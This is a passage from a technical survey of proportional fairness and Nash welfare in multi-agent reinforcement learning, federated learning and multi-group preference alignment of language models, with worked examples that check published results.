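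The paper first applies this to games in which two agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T and the cooperator gets S. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, T > R > P > S, so each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

Cooperation is stable if neither agent gains by defecting alone, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. When both cooperate, each agent's objective is (1 + c) ln R. An agent that defects alone gets ln T + c ln S. Cooperation is therefore stable if

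(1 + c) ln R ≥ ln T + c ln S, or c ≥ ln(T/R) / ln(R/S).

The numerator is the defector's gain and the denominator is the harm to the other agent, both on a logarithmic scale. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the threshold is ln(4/3)/ln 3, or about 0.26. The threshold never exceeds 1 in games where cooperation gives the larger total (2R > T + S), because that condition implies R² > TS.

A weight above the threshold doesn't ensure that agents will cooperate. Mutual defection is also stable when (1 + c) ln P ≥ ln S + c ln T, which in this example holds for every c up to 1. Agents that start by defecting may therefore keep defecting at any weight between 0.26 and 1.

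The threshold also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the threshold from 0.26 to 0.44. The paper's general definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff before taking logarithms, which would reduce both S and the threshold to zero. Its analysis of the dilemmas instead assumes that all payoffs are positive and leaves them unchanged.

### The threshold changes when agents can randomise

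For games with many steps, the paper replaces each agent's payoff with that agent's value from the starting state. The logarithm then applies to an expectation, as in the first objective of the previous section, which changes the threshold.

Suppose one agent in the example always cooperates and the other defects with probability q. Their expected payoffs are 3 − 2q and 3 + q, so the second agent's objective is

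ln(3 + q) + c ln(3 − 2q).

Its slope at q = 0 is (1 − 2c)/3, which is positive when c is below 1/2. At c = 0.3, defecting all the time lowers the objective from 1.43 to 1.39, but defecting 30% of the time raises it to 1.46. Full cooperation is therefore stable only if c is at least 1/2.

| What the logarithm applies to | Cooperation is stable if | Mutual defection is stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome's payoff | c ≥ 0.26 | c ≤ 1 |
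| Expected payoffs | c ≥ 0.5 | c ≤ 0.5 |

The second row gives the cooperation threshold for agents that add up payoffs without logarithms, (T − R)/(R − S). When both agents have the same value, dividing each change by that value does not affect the comparison. The published threshold of 0.26 is therefore correct for the one-shot game but too low for learning agents that maximise logarithms of values.

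The longer games often begin in random positions, and the objective takes logarithms separately for each starting state before averaging. An agent that starts in a bad position therefore isn't assumed to make up for it in other episodes.

### Learning with an altruism weight

Each agent learns from *advantages*. An action's advantage for agent j is how much more reward j can expect after that action than under the current policy on average. Using the value-weighted gradient described in the previous section, agent i combines everyone's advantages into

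Aᵢ/Vᵢ + c Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aⱼ/Vⱼ,

where each V is the value from the starting state.

Suppose agent 1 has a value of 10 and agent 2 has a value of 2. Agent 1 can do a job that lowers its own value by 1 and raises agent 2's by 0.5. A utilitarian agent learns to avoid the job because it lowers the total. But agent 1's combined advantage is −1/10 + c × 0.5/2, which is positive if c is above 0.4, so a sufficiently altruistic agent learns to do it.

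The paper builds two algorithms on this formula. *Fair MAA2C* applies it directly. *Fair MAPPO* inserts it into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how far each update can change action probabilities. PPO's theory assumes an ordinary advantage, so the substitution lacks a proof.

### The CleanUp experiment

The test was CleanUp, a game in which agents earn rewards only by picking apples. Apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning the river. Seven agents played, each with its own neural networks and a view of only part of the map. Episodes were kept to 100 steps so that starting near the apples was a real advantage.

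With full altruism (c = 1), agents trained on the proportional fairness objective picked about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven got similar amounts. Agents trained on the utilitarian objective levelled off at around 40. Only two of them learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. Their *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything, was near 0.8. It would be 0.71 if two of the seven agents split all the apples equally and 0.86 if one took them all.

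The utilitarian agents were trained to maximise the total number of apples, so their two-thirds shortfall shows that this objective was hard to learn from. The paper attributes the difficulty to each agent receiving credit for everyone's apples whatever it did itself, so that its reward gave it little information about its own actions. Dividing by values reduces this problem because it gives less weight to the successes of agents that already harvest a lot.

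The results for different altruism weights support this explanation. With Fair MAPPO, a weight of 0.7 gave the most apples, while full altruism gave the fewest and the worst Gini coefficient. A weight of 0.2 also reduced the harvest, because agents cleaned too little. All the Gini coefficients were between about 0.05 and 0.2. Fair MAA2C did best at 0.5, but its training was too unstable for a firm comparison.

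A simple model shows why a weight below 1 can do so little harm. Suppose seven agents each divide their time between cleaning and harvesting, and each agent's harvest is its own harvesting time multiplied by the group's total cleaning time. If each agent chooses its best response to the others, the outcome is as follows.

| Altruism weight | Time each agent spends cleaning | Harvest, compared with the best possible |
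|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

In this model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.7 lowers the harvest by only 2%, so a modest improvement in learning would compensate. The loss is much larger if the weight is reduced to 0.2.

The experiment didn't test utilitarian agents that gave other agents' rewards a weight below 1, so lowering that weight might provide part of the benefit attributed to fairness. The paper also acknowledges that it tested only one game and that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples. It recommends comparison with stronger utilitarian algorithms, and it doesn't prove that its own algorithms converge to any equilibrium.

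### Updating one agent at a time

Several of these gaps are the subject of a June 2026 paper from the same group. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set the altruism weight to 1, so that all agents share one objective, and extended it to the whole alpha-fair family. Their *fair advantage* of a joint action a in state s is

A_F(s, a) = Σⱼ Aⱼ(s, a) / (ν + Vⱼ)^α,

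where Vⱼ is again the value from the starting state and ν is a small constant that keeps the denominator positive. (As in the previous section, such a constant shifts the zero point.) With α = 0 this is the ordinary sum of advantages, and with α = 1 it corresponds to proportional fairness.

The method changes policies in sequence, because simultaneous changes can cancel each other out. Suppose a river needs one cleaner and two agents are both harvesting. Each would improve the shared objective by switching to cleaning, but if both switch, nobody harvests. The idealised algorithm avoids this as follows:

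1. Compute the fair advantages under the current policies.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose the policy with the largest expected fair advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy.
4. Let each later agent do the same, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it.
5. Return to step 1.

The penalty is a constant C times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. Xu and colleagues proved that the shared objective rises by at least the sum of the agents' expected fair advantages minus their penalties. An agent can always keep its current policy, which makes both terms zero, so no agent has to contribute a negative amount. The objective therefore never falls from one round to the next, and because it is bounded, it converges.

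They also concluded that every limit point of the policies is a Nash equilibrium of the shared objective. Their proof wrongly uses an upper bound on improvement that weights states by how often the old policy visits them, although an agent's new policy may visit other states more often. The conclusion still holds, because the proof also shows that at a limit point no agent can improve the expected fair advantage in any state, however often the agents visit it.

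A Nash equilibrium can still fall well short of the fair optimum. Suppose a river becomes clean only if two agents both work on it. They get 3 each if both clean and 2 each if neither does. If only one cleans, it gets 1 and the other gets 2. The product of utilities is highest, at 9, when both clean. It is 4 when neither does, and it drops to 2 if one agent then starts cleaning alone. Neither agent cleaning is therefore an equilibrium, and training that updates one agent at a time can't leave it, so the result depends on the initial policies.

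The guarantee also requires extremely small steps. With α = 1, seven agents, advantages of up to 1, ν = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 31 million. Xu and colleagues therefore built two practical versions. *α-fair HATRPO* replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and *α-fair HAPPO* uses PPO's simpler limit. Both also estimate advantages with neural networks, so although their design is based on the proof, they aren't guaranteed to improve at every update.

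### Results in Harvest and CleanUp

Xu and colleagues tested both versions at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in episodes of 500 steps, and compared them with the same trust-region algorithms trained on total reward and with the earlier Fair MAPPO at full altruism.

One of the games was Common Harvest, in which apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply. By the end of training, the agents kept some apples growing throughout each episode. The fair versions harvested slightly more than their utilitarian counterparts and had lower Gini coefficients. Higher values of α generally gave more equal results, except for HAPPO at 1.5. Fair MAPPO matched α-fair HATRPO in both total harvest and equality. It picked more apples than α-fair HAPPO but distributed them less equally.

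In CleanUp, higher values of α again gave more equal results, but the fair versions harvested barely more in total than the utilitarian ones. Fair MAPPO also seemed to do better than the new fair algorithms, so the theoretical guarantee had no clear practical benefit in either game. The small gap between fair and utilitarian training suggests that the earlier difference between 120 and 40 apples was largely due to a weak utilitarian learner, although the longer episodes may have contributed.

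These comparisons are rough. The published curves are moving averages, with bands showing the highest and lowest values in each window. The bands show how much results fluctuated during training, not how much they would vary between training runs. The Gini coefficient, like Jain's index, measures equality, not proportional fairness.

Training became unstable when α was above 1. With ν = 0.1, an agent with a value of 0 counts about 10 times as much in the fair advantage as an agent with a value of 10 at α = 0.5, 100 times at α = 1, and 1,000 times at α = 1.5. Every agent's learning then depends heavily on the worst performer, and if that agent fails to explore, the others receive erratic signals. At α = 1.5, HAPPO's harvest in CleanUp sometimes fell sharply. Smaller steps partly help. For HATRPO in the same game, Xu and colleagues cut the KL divergence limit to a tenth of its usual size. Proportional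 fairness is therefore a safer setting than values closer to max-min fairness, unless protecting the worst-off agent justifies slower and less reliable training.

The method requires positive rewards, and its theory assumes that agents observe the full state, which is rare outside simulations.

### Gradient conflicts and reward penalties

Another approach keeps an agent's own objective separate from the fair one. The agent calculates a gradient for each objective, which is the direction to change its policy to improve that objective. The gradients conflict if following one would worsen the other objective. FCGrad (Kim and Sycara, 2025) adjusts the gradients to resolve such conflicts. Xu and colleagues object that it comes with no analysis of the equilibria it reaches and is hard to interpret. An altruism weight at least sets in advance how much of its own log-value an agent should give up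 for others.

Penalties are simpler to add to existing software. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, introduced Fair-PPO, which compares two groups, such as agents that move at normal speed and agents with impaired mobility. In its main version, it subtracts from the PPO objective a multiple of

a |Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + b |V̄₁ − V̄₀|.

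The first term is the gap between the groups' average rewards in the last episode, and the second is the gap between their average predicted rewards. The weights a and b set how much the past and expected gaps count.

As printed, the formula gives the policy little guidance. The first term contains only rewards that agents have already received, so its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. The second term can shrink if the predictions become more alike, even if the groups' actual rewards don't. The penalty would be more effective inside the reward, where it would affect the advantages.

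La Malfa and colleagues tried 24 combinations of the two weights and compared them with ordinary PPO, FEN and SOTO. One test was a simulated hospital in which three agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors. There, they measured fairness by the reward gap between patients with and without impaired mobility.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in average reward |
|---|---|---|
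| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25 and b = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The fairest of these policies reduced the gap by 22% compared with PPO but treated 35% fewer patients. SOTO had a larger gap than PPO but treated more than twice as many patients. SOTO might well score better on proportional fairness, because both groups could be better off despite the larger gap. Checking this would require each group's average reward, not just the difference between the two.

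A gap can also be small because all agents do badly. In the other test, agents planted, ripened and ate berries, and some could move only every second turn. FEN had the smallest gap between fast and slow agents, but its agents ate until the berries ran out. FEN also had the lowest average reward and the highest Gini coefficient. Fair-PPO and SOTO achieved similar combinations of fairness and reward.

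### Fairness as a constraint

A fixed penalty doesn't ensure any particular level of fairness. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, set a minimum level instead and adjust the penalty during training. They measure fairness by applying Jain's index to workloads, the number of useful tasks each agent completes, and require it to be at least τ. The agents maximise

team reward − λ(τ − Jain's index),

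and the algorithm raises the multiplier λ when the index is below τ and lowers it when the index is above. This resembles the way a network link raises its price when demand exceeds capacity, with λ as the shadow price of the fairness requirement. The set of workloads that meet the requirement is convex, but the policies are neural networks, so convex optimisation theory doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy that satisfies it.

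Ekpo and colleagues tested the method on three agents with different skills that resuscitate a simulated patient. Without a fairness requirement, the agents completed the task in 83% of episodes, and the workload index was 0.33, the lowest possible value for three agents. A fixed penalty with λ = 30 raised these figures to 90% and 0.47. With τ = 0.85, the adaptive method reached a success rate of 86% and an index of 0.93. A looser requirement of τ = 0.55 gave the highest success rate, 93%, and an index of 0.60.

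The paper also reports that the agents met the requirement in 99% to 100% of evaluation episodes, but this doesn't fit its workload figures. At τ = 0.75, the average index was 0.67. If 99% of episodes had reached 0.75, the average would have been at least 0.74. The two measures must therefore come from different data or calculations, so the reported compliance rate is not reliable evidence that agents shared the work as required.

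The multiplier reached its upper limit of 20 in every run at τ = 0.85, so by the end the method applied a constant penalty. That penalty was between the fixed strengths of 10 and 30 that Ekpo and colleagues tested, yet the workload index was about twice as high. The improvement probably comes from how the penalty measures imbalance or how it changes early in training, not just from its final strength.

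Equal workloads are also a different goal from proportional fairness. All three agents receive the same team reward, so if that reward is their utility, the proportionally fair policy is the one that maximises it, however unequal the work. A workload constraint is useful when effort is a burden that the reward leaves out, as it would be for hospital staff. If the aim is to divide benefits that differ between agents, maximising the sum of log-values does this without a target for equality.

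## Training one model for many parties

Parties can also share a trained model, in which case each party's utility is how well the model performs for that party. The model has a single set of parameters, so a change that helps one party may hurt another.

### PropFair and the loss ceiling

In *federated learning*, clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the model, each client adjusts it on its own data, and the server averages the results. The standard algorithm, FedAvg, minimises the clients' average *loss* (a measure of prediction error), weighted by each client's share of the data. If utility is minus the loss, this is the utilitarian rule. Agnostic Federated Learning (AFL) minimises the largest loss among clients, which is a max-min objective.

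Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, added a proportionally fair method, PropFair. They first needed a positive utility that rises as the model improves. Minimising the sum of log losses would not work, because losses of 1/3 and 2/3 have a smaller product than two losses of 1/2, so the objective would prefer the unequal pair. PropFair instead subtracts each client's loss fᵢ from a ceiling M and maximises

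Σᵢ pᵢ ln(M − fᵢ),

where pᵢ is the client's share of the data. The ceiling is the loss at which a client's utility is zero.

By the chain rule, the gradient of −ln(M − fᵢ) is ∇fᵢ/(M − fᵢ). PropFair therefore multiplies each client's ordinary gradient by 1/(M − fᵢ) as well as by the weight pᵢ. For two clients with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the multipliers are as follows.

| Ceiling M | Client with loss 0.2 | Client with loss 0.8 | Ratio |
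|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.14 |

A high ceiling M makes the method nearly utilitarian. Zhang and colleagues tuned M for performance, choosing 5 for one dataset and 2 for the other three.

The logarithm is undefined when a loss exceeds the ceiling M, so PropFair replaces the curve with a straight line once the loss comes within ε of M, which fixes the multiplier at 1/ε. In the experiments, ε was 0.2, but Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by ε/M in that range, so the effective multiplier was only 1/M. With M = 2, a batch with a loss of 1.7 gets a multiplier of 3.3, while a batch with a loss of 1.9 gets 0.5, the same as a batch with no loss at all. Guessing at random among 100 classes gives a loss of about 4.6, so training on such a problem starts out as FedAvg. Clients whose losses remain very high then get less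 weight than clients with moderate losses.

The convergence proof avoids this range by assuming that no batch's loss exceeds M/2. All multipliers then lie between 1/M and 2/M, so no client's gradient can count more than twice as much as another's, apart from differences in data. Even then, the proof shows only that training gets close to a stationary point, which may not be the best model.

### How well PropFair serves the worst-off clients

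Zhang and colleagues compared PropFair with six other methods on three image-classification datasets and on predicting the next text character in Shakespeare's dialogue, where each speaking role was a client. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for PropFair and three of the baselines. The baseline q-FFL raises losses to a power so that large ones count for more.

| Dataset (clients) | Measure | FedAvg | AFL | q-FFL | PropFair |
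|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | Mean | 63.6 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 64.8 |
| | Worst 10% | 53.5 | 56.2 | 47.3 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (10) | Mean | 29.9 | 30.3 | 28.5 | 31.8 |
| | Worst 10% | 25.3 | 25.5 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| TinyImageNet (20) | Mean | 16.1 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| | Worst 10% | 11.8 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| Shakespeare (20) | Mean | 50.5 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| | Worst 10% | 48.3 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 49.8 |

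On the image datasets, PropFair had the highest accuracy for the worst-performing 10% of clients, although its lead on TinyImageNet was smaller than the variation between runs. AFL did better on Shakespeare. With ten clients, the worst 10% is a single client.

PropFair also had higher mean accuracy than FedAvg on every dataset, so part of its advantage may come from easier training rather than fairness. On CIFAR-10, the ceiling of 5 makes the clients' multipliers nearly equal, yet the worst client's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than under FedAvg. The multipliers also shrink as losses fall, which works like gradually reducing the learning rate.

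Every client took part in every round of these experiments, which is unrealistic for large networks of phones. *FedPCD* (2026) compares its method with ten others when only a few clients take part at a time. On CIFAR-10 with 5% participation, the worst client's accuracy was 0% under AFL and 41% under FedPCD. Training for the worst case can therefore fail the worst-off client when few clients take part in each round. Experiments with full participation cannot show whether PropFair's softer weighting would work well under these conditions.

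Accuracy on a client's own data can also be a misleading utility. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) gives the example of a client whose data all belong to one class, where a model can get a perfect score by always predicting that class, without having learned anything. The paper instead tests the model on data from all clients and scores it on the classes the client holds, so predicting those classes too often lowers the score.

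A shared ceiling also doesn't account for some clients' data being harder to fit than others'. Suppose one hospital's labels are so noisy that no model can get its loss below 0.7, while another hospital's loss could fall to 0.1. With M = 1, the first hospital's utility can never exceed 0.3, so it looks badly served even by the best possible model. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) gives each objective its own ceiling. It first lets the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then uses each one's loss at that point as its ceiling and maximises the sum of ln(ceiling − loss). Each party's utility is then its improvement over what it gets without cooperation.

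### Learning from groups that disagree

Language models raise the same problem, because users disagree about what a good response is. Developers commonly train these models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to increase the predicted reward. A single reward model combines everyone's preferences.

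Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate the danger of pooling feedback with three responses, A, B and C. Half the users give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives C 0.9 (the paper leaves this value general). If users always pick the response they prefer, every pair splits 50–50, so a pooled reward model rates all three equally. Choosing among them at random gives an average reward of 0.63, whereas always choosing C would give everyone 0.9.

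The example overstates the case against pooling. Zhong and colleagues' own theory uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring response a to response b is

1/(1 + e^(−[R(a) − R(b)])),

where R is the reward. People then choose more consistently when they care more, and C would beat A in 59% of the pooled comparisons. Pooling can still fail when preferences conflict in more complicated ways.

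Their alternative keeps the parties separate until the last step:

1. Estimate a reward function for each party from its own comparisons, using features that all parties share.
2. Find the range of reward functions that fit the data.
3. For each policy, compute the lowest Nash welfare consistent with those ranges.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The caution in steps 3 and 4 keeps the method from choosing responses that look good only because the data say little about them.

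Sharing features saves data. Suppose each of N parties gives n comparisons, a response has d features, and all the reward functions depend on just r combinations of those features. With failure probability δ, the error in each party's estimate is at most of order

√[r²/n + (dr² log d + r log(N/δ))/(Nn)].

Learning each party's rewards separately would give an error of order √(d/n). With 1,000 features, 1,000 parties and r = 3, sharing reduces the number of comparisons needed from each party by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. With only a few parties, sharing can make the bound worse.

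The policy's shortfall in Nash welfare also shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Zhong and colleagues proved that no method can improve this dependence on n. The shortfall also depends on how well the data cover the relevant responses. In the original version of the paper, those include each party's worst response, which serves as that party's zero point. The utilitarian rule has no zero point, so it needs data only about the best policy.

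The original version also calls the learned policy proportionally fair because no party can gain much without another losing. That property is only approximate Pareto efficiency, and the revised version corrects the claim. The policies are also deterministic, so the one with the largest Nash welfare may still fail Kelly's test.

A simulation in the revised version had 24 parties in three clusters with different tastes. The minimum number of comparisons per party varied from 150 to 3,000, and half the parties gave twice the minimum. At every sample size, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than pooling the data or learning each party's rewards separately. Pooling fell substantially short regardless of the amount of data, even when every party had equal weight. The simulation had only nine actions and no language model, so it tested the method's statistical performance rather than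 its practicality.

### Comparisons do not reveal a zero point

The most serious objection to using Nash welfare here is that the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but changes the product of utilities, so each group's zero point has to be set using other information.

Zhong and colleagues originally measured each group's utility relative to its worst available response. This removes the unknown constant, but the result depends on which responses count as available. Suppose response A gives two groups rewards of 3 and 1, response B gives them 2 and 2, and a refusal gives both 0. The product of utilities is 3 for A and 4 for B, so the rule selects B. Now add an insult aimed at the second group, worth 0 to the first group and −4 to the second. The second group's utilities all rise by 4,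 so the products become 15 for A and 12 for B, and the rule selects A. Adding the insult gives the second group a worse response, even though the rule doesn't select the insult.

Zhong and colleagues also mention using the rewards under a reference policy, such as the model before this round of training, as the baseline. An insult that the reference model never produces then has no effect on the baseline. This choice is better when the aim is to improve an existing model, but a group that already did well under the old model keeps its advantage. It also requires at least one new policy that improves on the old model for every group.

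A third option is to start from zero at every training step. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes this approach, due to Navon and colleagues, in which no change to the parameters counts as zero. If gₘ is the gradient of reward m and d is the update, the reward's gain is roughly gₘ · d. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of these gains over small updates gives

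d = Σₘ αₘgₘ, with αₘ = 1/(gₘ · d),

up to the length of the step. If two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 10, their weights are 1 and 0.1, so both rewards have equal influence on the update. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies these weights when it trains language models on several rewards. But each step ignores earlier gains, so a group that has already gained a lot gets no less consideration than one that has gained nothing. Fair steps therefore need not lead to the largest product of total gains.

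The utilitarian rule has a measurement problem, as Nash welfare does. It needs comparable units instead of zero points, and under the Bradley–Terry model the units reflect how consistently people choose. If one group's choices imply reward differences twice as large as another's, the utilitarian rule counts that group's preferences twice as much, even if its members just compare responses more carefully. Using a reference model as a common starting point is easier to defend than using consistency to measure how much people care.

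### Experiments with language models

There is still little direct evidence for Nash welfare in language models. *GTAlign* (2025) treats the user and the model as the two parties and gives each a welfare score. It compares four reward designs: the user's score alone, the model's score alone, a weighted sum of the two, and a weighted product. Training on the product gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. This supports products over sums, but the two parties were a user and a model, not groups of people who disagree.

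Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, deal with social groups directly. They cite earlier work in which a model's accuracy was 62% when it took on the persona of an Obama supporter, but 54% when it took on that of a Trump supporter. TriAlign treats each of 75 groups as an agent and maximises the average of

Rᵢ + λ ln(Rᵢ + ε),

where Rᵢ is the group's total reward and λ sets the strength of the Nash term. The reward also includes a penalty for differences in accuracy between groups. The paper reports smaller gaps in accuracy together with better personalisation, but the penalty could account for much of that.

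The training formula also departs from the objective. It trains the model to imitate recorded responses, weighting each by a factor that includes (Q + ε)^(λ/β), where Q is the response's expected future reward and β controls how strongly rewards affect the weights. This correctly favours better responses within a group, but it also gives more weight to groups that are already well served. With λ = β and a negligible ε, a response worth 0.8 gets four times the weight of one worth 0.2. By contrast, PropFair with M = 1 gives a party with utility 0.2 four times the weight of one with utility 0.8.

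*APPA* (2026) increases the weight of groups with low past rewards, much as a wireless scheduler favours users with low average rates. It trained three small language models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on survey questions where groups' opinions differ. Compared with averaging the groups' rewards, it improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28%. It also achieved higher overall alignment than a max-min rule in most configurations. Maximising Nash welfare is meant to produce this kind of compromise, although APPA uses a different rule.

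An older result is less encouraging. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that people with different views could accept. Utilitarian, max-min and Nash objectives led to similar average ratings and similar results for the most dissatisfied participants. Zhong and colleagues attribute the similarity to the particular data and criticise the experiment for ignoring zero points. A simpler explanation is that the objectives differ little when a good compromise exists, as with response C above.

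### The result depends on who counts as a group

Even with agreed zero points, somebody has to decide which people form a group. Suppose half of group 1 wants only response A, the other half wants only B, and group 2 wants only A. Group 1's average utility is 0.5 whichever response the model gives, so maximising the product of the two groups' average utilities always selects A and ignores the people who want B. If the groups are equally large and the product is taken over individuals instead, the model should give B a quarter of the time.

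It is natural to count individuals rather than groups, but few people provide enough comparisons to train their own reward model. Sharing features across people reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person, but some are still needed. Weighting groups by size prevents a small group from having as much influence as a large one, but it does not address disagreement within a group.

The data can also set the weights without anyone choosing them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models retrained on those of their own outputs that groups with different tastes select. If one group has weight q in the selection and the groups like entirely different outputs, the weighted Nash solution gives that group a share q of the outputs, just as weights set the shares of a single link. In simulations, retraining led to this share when the groups' tastes were far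 apart, but matched it less closely when they overlapped. A group that makes more of the selections therefore gets more of the model's outputs, whether or not it represents more people.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead protects many possible groups at once. It measures a method's *distortion*, the largest factor by which the best fixed mix of responses could beat the learned one in average utility. Its method, GLHF, asymptotically gives every group on a list the best distortion bound possible for the whole population, even if the groups overlap. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so listing 10,000 groups instead of 100 doubles this logarithmic factor. It also grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group, so a smallest group of 1% of users requires ten times as much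 data as one of 10%.

In experiments with human ratings of coffee and ratings generated by a language model, GLHF produced less distortion in every group tested than methods that ignore groups. Its guarantee covers average utility within each group, not Nash welfare between groups. A planner can group people by age, region and opinion at the same time, so the choice of a single grouping matters less. However, the planner must name the groups in advance, and an unlisted minority gets no guarantee of its own.

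## Checking whether a learned outcome is proportionally fair

Training with the right objective can still produce a poor policy, so the learned outcome needs its own test. Kelly's condition can serve as that test regardless of how the outcome was produced. Applying it requires measuring every agent's utility and searching for better alternatives.

### Searching for the strongest objection

Let x be the finished allocation or policy, and n the number of agents. The tester measures each utility uᵢ(x), then looks for the feasible alternative y that maximizes Σᵢ uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x). Subtracting n from that maximum gives the largest total proportional gain, G.

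The current utilities are constants, so this is a utilitarian problem in which agent i has weight 1/uᵢ(x). With divisible resources, linear utilities and linear constraints, it is a linear programme. To test a policy, one can run any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the reward Σᵢ rᵢ/Vᵢ, keeping each Vᵢ fixed at its value under that policy.

G also limits how far x falls short of the best possible sum of logarithms. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, any alternative y satisfies

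Σᵢ ln uᵢ(y) − Σᵢ ln uᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ [uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x) − 1] ≤ G.

This includes the y with the largest sum of logarithms, so the shortfall is at most G. If G is 0.01, no alternative can raise the product of utilities by more than about 1%. Xu and colleagues apply the same inequality to the values of policies. They cover the whole alpha-fair family by dividing each change in value by Vᵢ^α instead of Vᵢ.

For the equal split on two links, G is 1, while the true shortfall is ln(4/27) − ln(1/8), or about 0.17. By the earlier limit, Nash welfare can rise by at most a factor of r, the largest average ratio of new to old utility. This gives a slightly tighter bound on the shortfall, n ln r, which is 0.86 here, still about five times the true value.

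The bounds are loose because they use the slope of the logarithms at x, and the slope changes between x and y. If the long flow's rate moves halfway from 1/2 to the fair 1/3, G falls from 1 to 0.43, while the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its earlier value, 0.04. A small G is therefore strong evidence of proportional fairness, but the welfare shortfall can be small even when G is large.

The improvement from mixing x with the alternative found by the search is a lower bound on the shortfall. In the two-link example, the alternative gives the long flow a rate of zero. Using it a third of the time and the equal split the rest of the time produces exactly the proportionally fair rates, so the bound equals the full shortfall of 0.17. Mixing two policies means drawing one of them at random at the start of each episode, and agents that act separately need a shared random signal to make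 the same choice.

The ratio r also extends the core guarantee to imperfect allocations. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a group given a share of the resource proportional to its size could not provide every member with at least r times their current utility and at least one member with more than that. On the two links, the short flows' proportional share would give them exactly r = 4/3 times their current rates, so this guarantee is tight even where the bound on logarithms is not.

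A learned search can miss the best alternative and so underestimate G, which makes finding no improvement weaker evidence than finding one. In small problems, the tester can solve the programme over state-action frequencies exactly, or use prices to bound G from above. The result also depends on which alternatives count as feasible, because a central learner may find a policy that agents with partial views could never carry out.

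### Why an equality index is not a test

Many recent experiments report how equal the agents' outcomes are instead. The two common measures are

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²ū) and Jain = (Σᵢ uᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ uᵢ²),

where ū is the average utility. The equal split on two links gets perfect scores of 0 and 1, although it is not proportionally fair. The proportionally fair allocation scores 0.13 and 0.93. Neither formula takes account of the alternatives, so neither can reflect what equality costs.

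An experiment in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. Kim and Sycara trained a green agent and a red agent in a game where 15 of every 16 coins are green. An agent earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Their method, FCGrad, is designed to equalise returns and nearly did so, with a Gini coefficient of 0.01.

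Proportional fairness would give unequal returns here. Suppose the agents collect every coin. If each takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent earns 1 per 16 coins. Each green coin that the red agent takes instead lowers the green agent's return by 3 and raises the red agent's by 1. The product of returns is largest when the red agent takes two green coins, which gives the green agent 9 and the red agent 3. Equal returns would be 4.5 each. The proportionally fair outcome has a Gini coefficient of 0.25 and a Jain's index of 0.80.

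*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient to judge deals in a negotiation game for six language-model agents, in which five can agree a deal without the sixth. If five players gain equally and the sixth gets zero utility, the coefficient is only 0.17 and Jain's index is 0.83. By both measures, this deal is fairer than the 9 and 3 in the coin game, so any threshold on either index that accepts the coin outcome also accepts the deal.

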